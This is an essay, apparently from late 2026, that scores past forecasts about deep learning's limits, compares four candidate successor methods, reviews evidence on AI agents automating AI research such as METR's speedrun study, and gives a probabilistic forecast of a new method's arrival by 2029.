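In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be nearing diminishing returns from scale. He also argued that better word prediction wasn't the same as comprehension, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. ChatGPT came out eight months after the article and GPT-4 a year after it, so he misjudged how close deep learning was to its limits.

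Marcus's point about symbols has held up better. Language models now write programs and formal proofs that ordinary symbolic software checks. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) puts the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician released with Claude, at about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. Marcus can reasonably count that as a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, though it didn't require abandoning deep learning.

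In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg reported similar trouble at several companies. Orion became GPT-4.5, and the reports accurately described OpenAI's pretraining over the following year.

Reasoning models kept AI capabilities rising after the reports, and pretraining itself recovered in 2026. Many people had wrongly taken the reports to mean that pretraining had reached its limit or that AI would slow down. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's loss data as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining had not levelled off.

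Sutskever's talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 is harder to score. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on, and he named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors. Agents and longer reasoning did dominate 2025. But pretraining didn't end, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. If companies achieved this with a different mix of data, the prediction may still count as correct, because he specified pretraining "as people knew it", but on that reading it ruled out very little.

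In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Nobody can check that forecast before late 2030. He also expected the current approach to fade, with the leading companies' results becoming similar while their revenue stayed enormous. A year later, the approach showed no sign of fading.

Two insiders did better over shorter periods. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, called reasoning the biggest opportunity of 2025 because it still had plenty of room for more compute, data and efficiency. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* quotes Jakub Pachocki promising "extremely significant improvements in the medium term" at the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The fall in loss and the results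 in mathematics followed within months. Both men knew about unreleased work, which is a good reason to trust insiders' forecasts for the next year but not for the next decade.

### Four candidates and their advocates

**Continual learning** means that a model keeps learning after its release. Today's models can read notes about earlier work, but their parameters stay fixed, so they learn nothing permanent from the tasks they do for a customer. Sutskever told Patel that the term AGI had misled people, because humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning on the job. He imagines releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do.

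The main obstacle is that a network stores its skills in shared parameters, so learning a new skill can damage an old one. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Google researchers, proposes a partial answer in which different parts of a network update at different speeds. Their design, Hope, did better at language modelling than a standard Transformer of the same size. But the largest version had only about 1.3 billion parameters, and many designs have looked good at that size.

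**World models** are the choice of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he argues that a machine needs an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, so that it can plan. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody can predict, such as the movement of each leaf. His alternative turns the visible part x and the hidden part y into abstract summaries, s_x and s_y, and trains the network to make

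distance(s_y, predictor(s_x, z))

small, where z stands for whatever x leaves undecided. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned this way from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory to pick up and place new objects, with success rates of about 65 to 80%. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is a long way from the general planner LeCun describes.

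*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, argues that AI systems should **learn from experience** because imitating human data can't take them far beyond human knowledge. It proposes agents that act and observe in one continuous stream, perhaps for years, and whose rewards come from measurable results, such as a heart rate or an exam mark, instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Its example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

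Reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable answers is already a narrow form of learning from experience. METR (2026) suggests it as one explanation for why language models began to make discoveries. In April 2025, Patel could still ask why models that had memorised so much had not made a single discovery. Learning from a long stream of experience, in which results may arrive weeks after the action that caused them, remains untested.

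**Better generalisation** is Sutskever's own goal. He told Patel that evolution may explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, but is unlikely to have prepared them for mathematics or programming. Since people learn those quickly and reliably too, he infers that they have a better learning method rather than more built-in knowledge. He acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than people assume, which would complicate the argument. His reasoning makes it plausible that a better method exists, but doesn't indicate how to find it. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no results that outsiders could check.

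| Candidate | Who is paying for it | An early sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Google; Core Automation | A released model improves over a hundred tasks for one customer by changing its own parameters, and keeps its older skills |
| World models | Meta; LeCun's company AMI Labs | A robot carries out long tasks in unfamiliar buildings after a few hours of robot data |
| Learning from experience | Google DeepMind; Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence | An agent improves at work whose results arrive weeks later, without people grading its steps |
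| Better generalisation | Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by November 2025 | Training on one subject raises performance on unrelated ones, or a model learns a skill from a hundredth of the usual examples |

Patel told Sutskever that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had ever raised. Sutskever answered that larger companies divide their compute among products and many lines of research, so their advantage in compute for a new idea is smaller than it looks.

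The candidates overlap. Silver and Sutton's agents would have to learn continually, and a continual learner that generalised badly would make too many mistakes while learning to be worth employing. If I had to bet on one, I would choose continual learning, because customers would notice it at once and several groups have concrete designs. Sutskever's idea would change more if it worked, but we know much less about it.

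### AI systems as the source of new methods

AI may discover the next method. In the post that published OpenAI's loss data, Pachocki compared pretraining with mathematics, where AI had recently produced a rush of results. He wrote that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He also expected further transformative abilities once the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70.

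Cotra and Denain calculated a fall of 0.156 a year for 2026. At that pace, a model at 0.76 would reach that window in five or six months, compared with about three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Nobody knows what would happen there. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

OpenAI has evidence that its agents are getting better at research work. Huxiu reports that their unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. In September, OpenAI said that AI agents did three days of work for each day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Investors are also backing companies that want AI to improve itself. 杨, in *AI面临失控？*, lists $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence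 and $50 million for Inherent.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows more about results than a count of days worked does. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their techniques came from. Those records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Techniques imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, invention supplied only about 14% of the gain. But one invention, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

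Four records credited an AI agent along with a person, and METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep. The recent human records weren't very different, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people do.

METR (2026) then ran agents on the speedrun itself and compared them with people by cost. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. With up to $10,000 each, Claude Opus 4.8 found a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models found no improvements that held up in a second test. The contest's maintainer would have accepted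 about 70% of the newer agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost for humans to achieve a 1% gain. If that cost is $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it is $1,000, the horizon falls to $120.

Newer models do better on the nanoGPT speedrun. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks and about 14,000 chip-hours on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people. In a later Prime Intellect test, agents started from 3,290 steps when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. That is a large improvement between models, but people had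 already made most of the same progress, and some of their solutions may have been in the training data.

METR also looked for faster discovery in public records, and by August 2026 it had found a sharp rise in discovered software vulnerabilities and a probable rise in mathematical results. In OpenSSL, a widely used security library, the number of vulnerabilities found went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation problems it tracked, which included the speedrun, a chess engine and data compression. This puzzled METR because agents had set records on several such problems. It suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, or that AI companies keep their best algorithms to themselves.

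The secrecy explanation is plausible, so public records could miss the start of Pachocki's avalanche. But the comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a proof checker can verify a proof with little compute, while showing that a pretraining method works at the frontier may take millions of dollars of compute. Even if agents produced a thousand promising ideas a week, a company would still have to choose a few to test at scale.

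Forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research sooner than they once did. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In August, Tworek expected human researchers to remain important for about two more years, although METR also quotes him joking that the meagre speedrun results left "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead". By November, Patel (2026) thought AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, as he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

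### A worked forecast to the end of 2029

A forecast needs an event that others can check. Here, a method counts as a breakthrough if, by 31 December 2029, at least two leading developers use it in products with more than ten million users each. It must be an architecture, a training signal or a place to use compute that no such product relied on in December 2026. Independent tests must also show either a compute-equivalent gain of at least three or an ability that older methods don't reach at any affordable scale.

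That definition is broad, so the right base rate is the one for any landmark since the Transformer, which is 58% within three years. More researchers and more capable AI raise the odds, while the need for a second developer and public evidence lowers them, though rivals usually follow within months. Sutskever expects rivals to follow next time too, because a release shows that something different is possible even if it doesn't show how. I would leave the estimate at about 60% within three years, with 25% by the end of 2027. About 15% seems reasonable for a model without attention taking over. The Lindy figure of 25% is too high because the successor would also have to go through years of scaling and adoption in the same period.

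The remaining questions assume that a method qualifies.

| Question | Estimate | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which method is it? | Continual learning 30%, long-run experience 25%, better generalisation 10%, world models 10%, something else 25% | The main change described in the developers' own technical accounts |
| Who had the idea? | Google 35%, OpenAI 20%, Anthropic 15%, another company 20%, a university or independent researcher 10% | Employer of the lead author of the earliest dated document that shows the method working in a neural network |
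| Did an AI system supply the central idea? | Yes 40% | The developers' account credits the AI and shows that no person had specified the change |
| Who scales it? | OpenAI 35%, Google 30%, Anthropic 20%, others 15% | Developer of the first model trained with the method on at least 10^25 FLOP |
| Who launches it? | OpenAI 35%, Google 25%, Anthropic 25%, others 15% | First company whose product using the method passes ten million users |

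Google leads on ideas because its researchers worked on four of the five first papers examined earlier, but five cases justify only a modest lead. The estimates for scaling roughly follow the companies' shares of compute. OpenAI's record of launching first still counts in its favor, but less than it did, because its early lead came largely from ChatGPT. Some progress on long-run experience would look like more of today's RL and wouldn't qualify, so its estimate is lower than the one for continual learning.

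The 40% for an AI inventor is the least certain number in the table. It balances the shallow speedrun results against the rapid improvement from one model to the next. Multiplying it by the 60% gives a 24% chance that a method invented by AI will be in wide use by the end of 2029. If the companies haven't disclosed where the method came from by the end of 2031, the two questions about its origin should be cancelled rather than resolved by a guess.

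A forecaster can score probabilities like these later with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the method arrives and 0.36 if it doesn't.

The estimates should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose one of the early signs appears, and it is three times as likely if a method will qualify as if none will. The odds of 60 to 40 then become 180 to 40, which raises the forecast to about 82%. A product launch with a striking score should change the forecast much less if the new method wasn't tested against the old one at equal compute.
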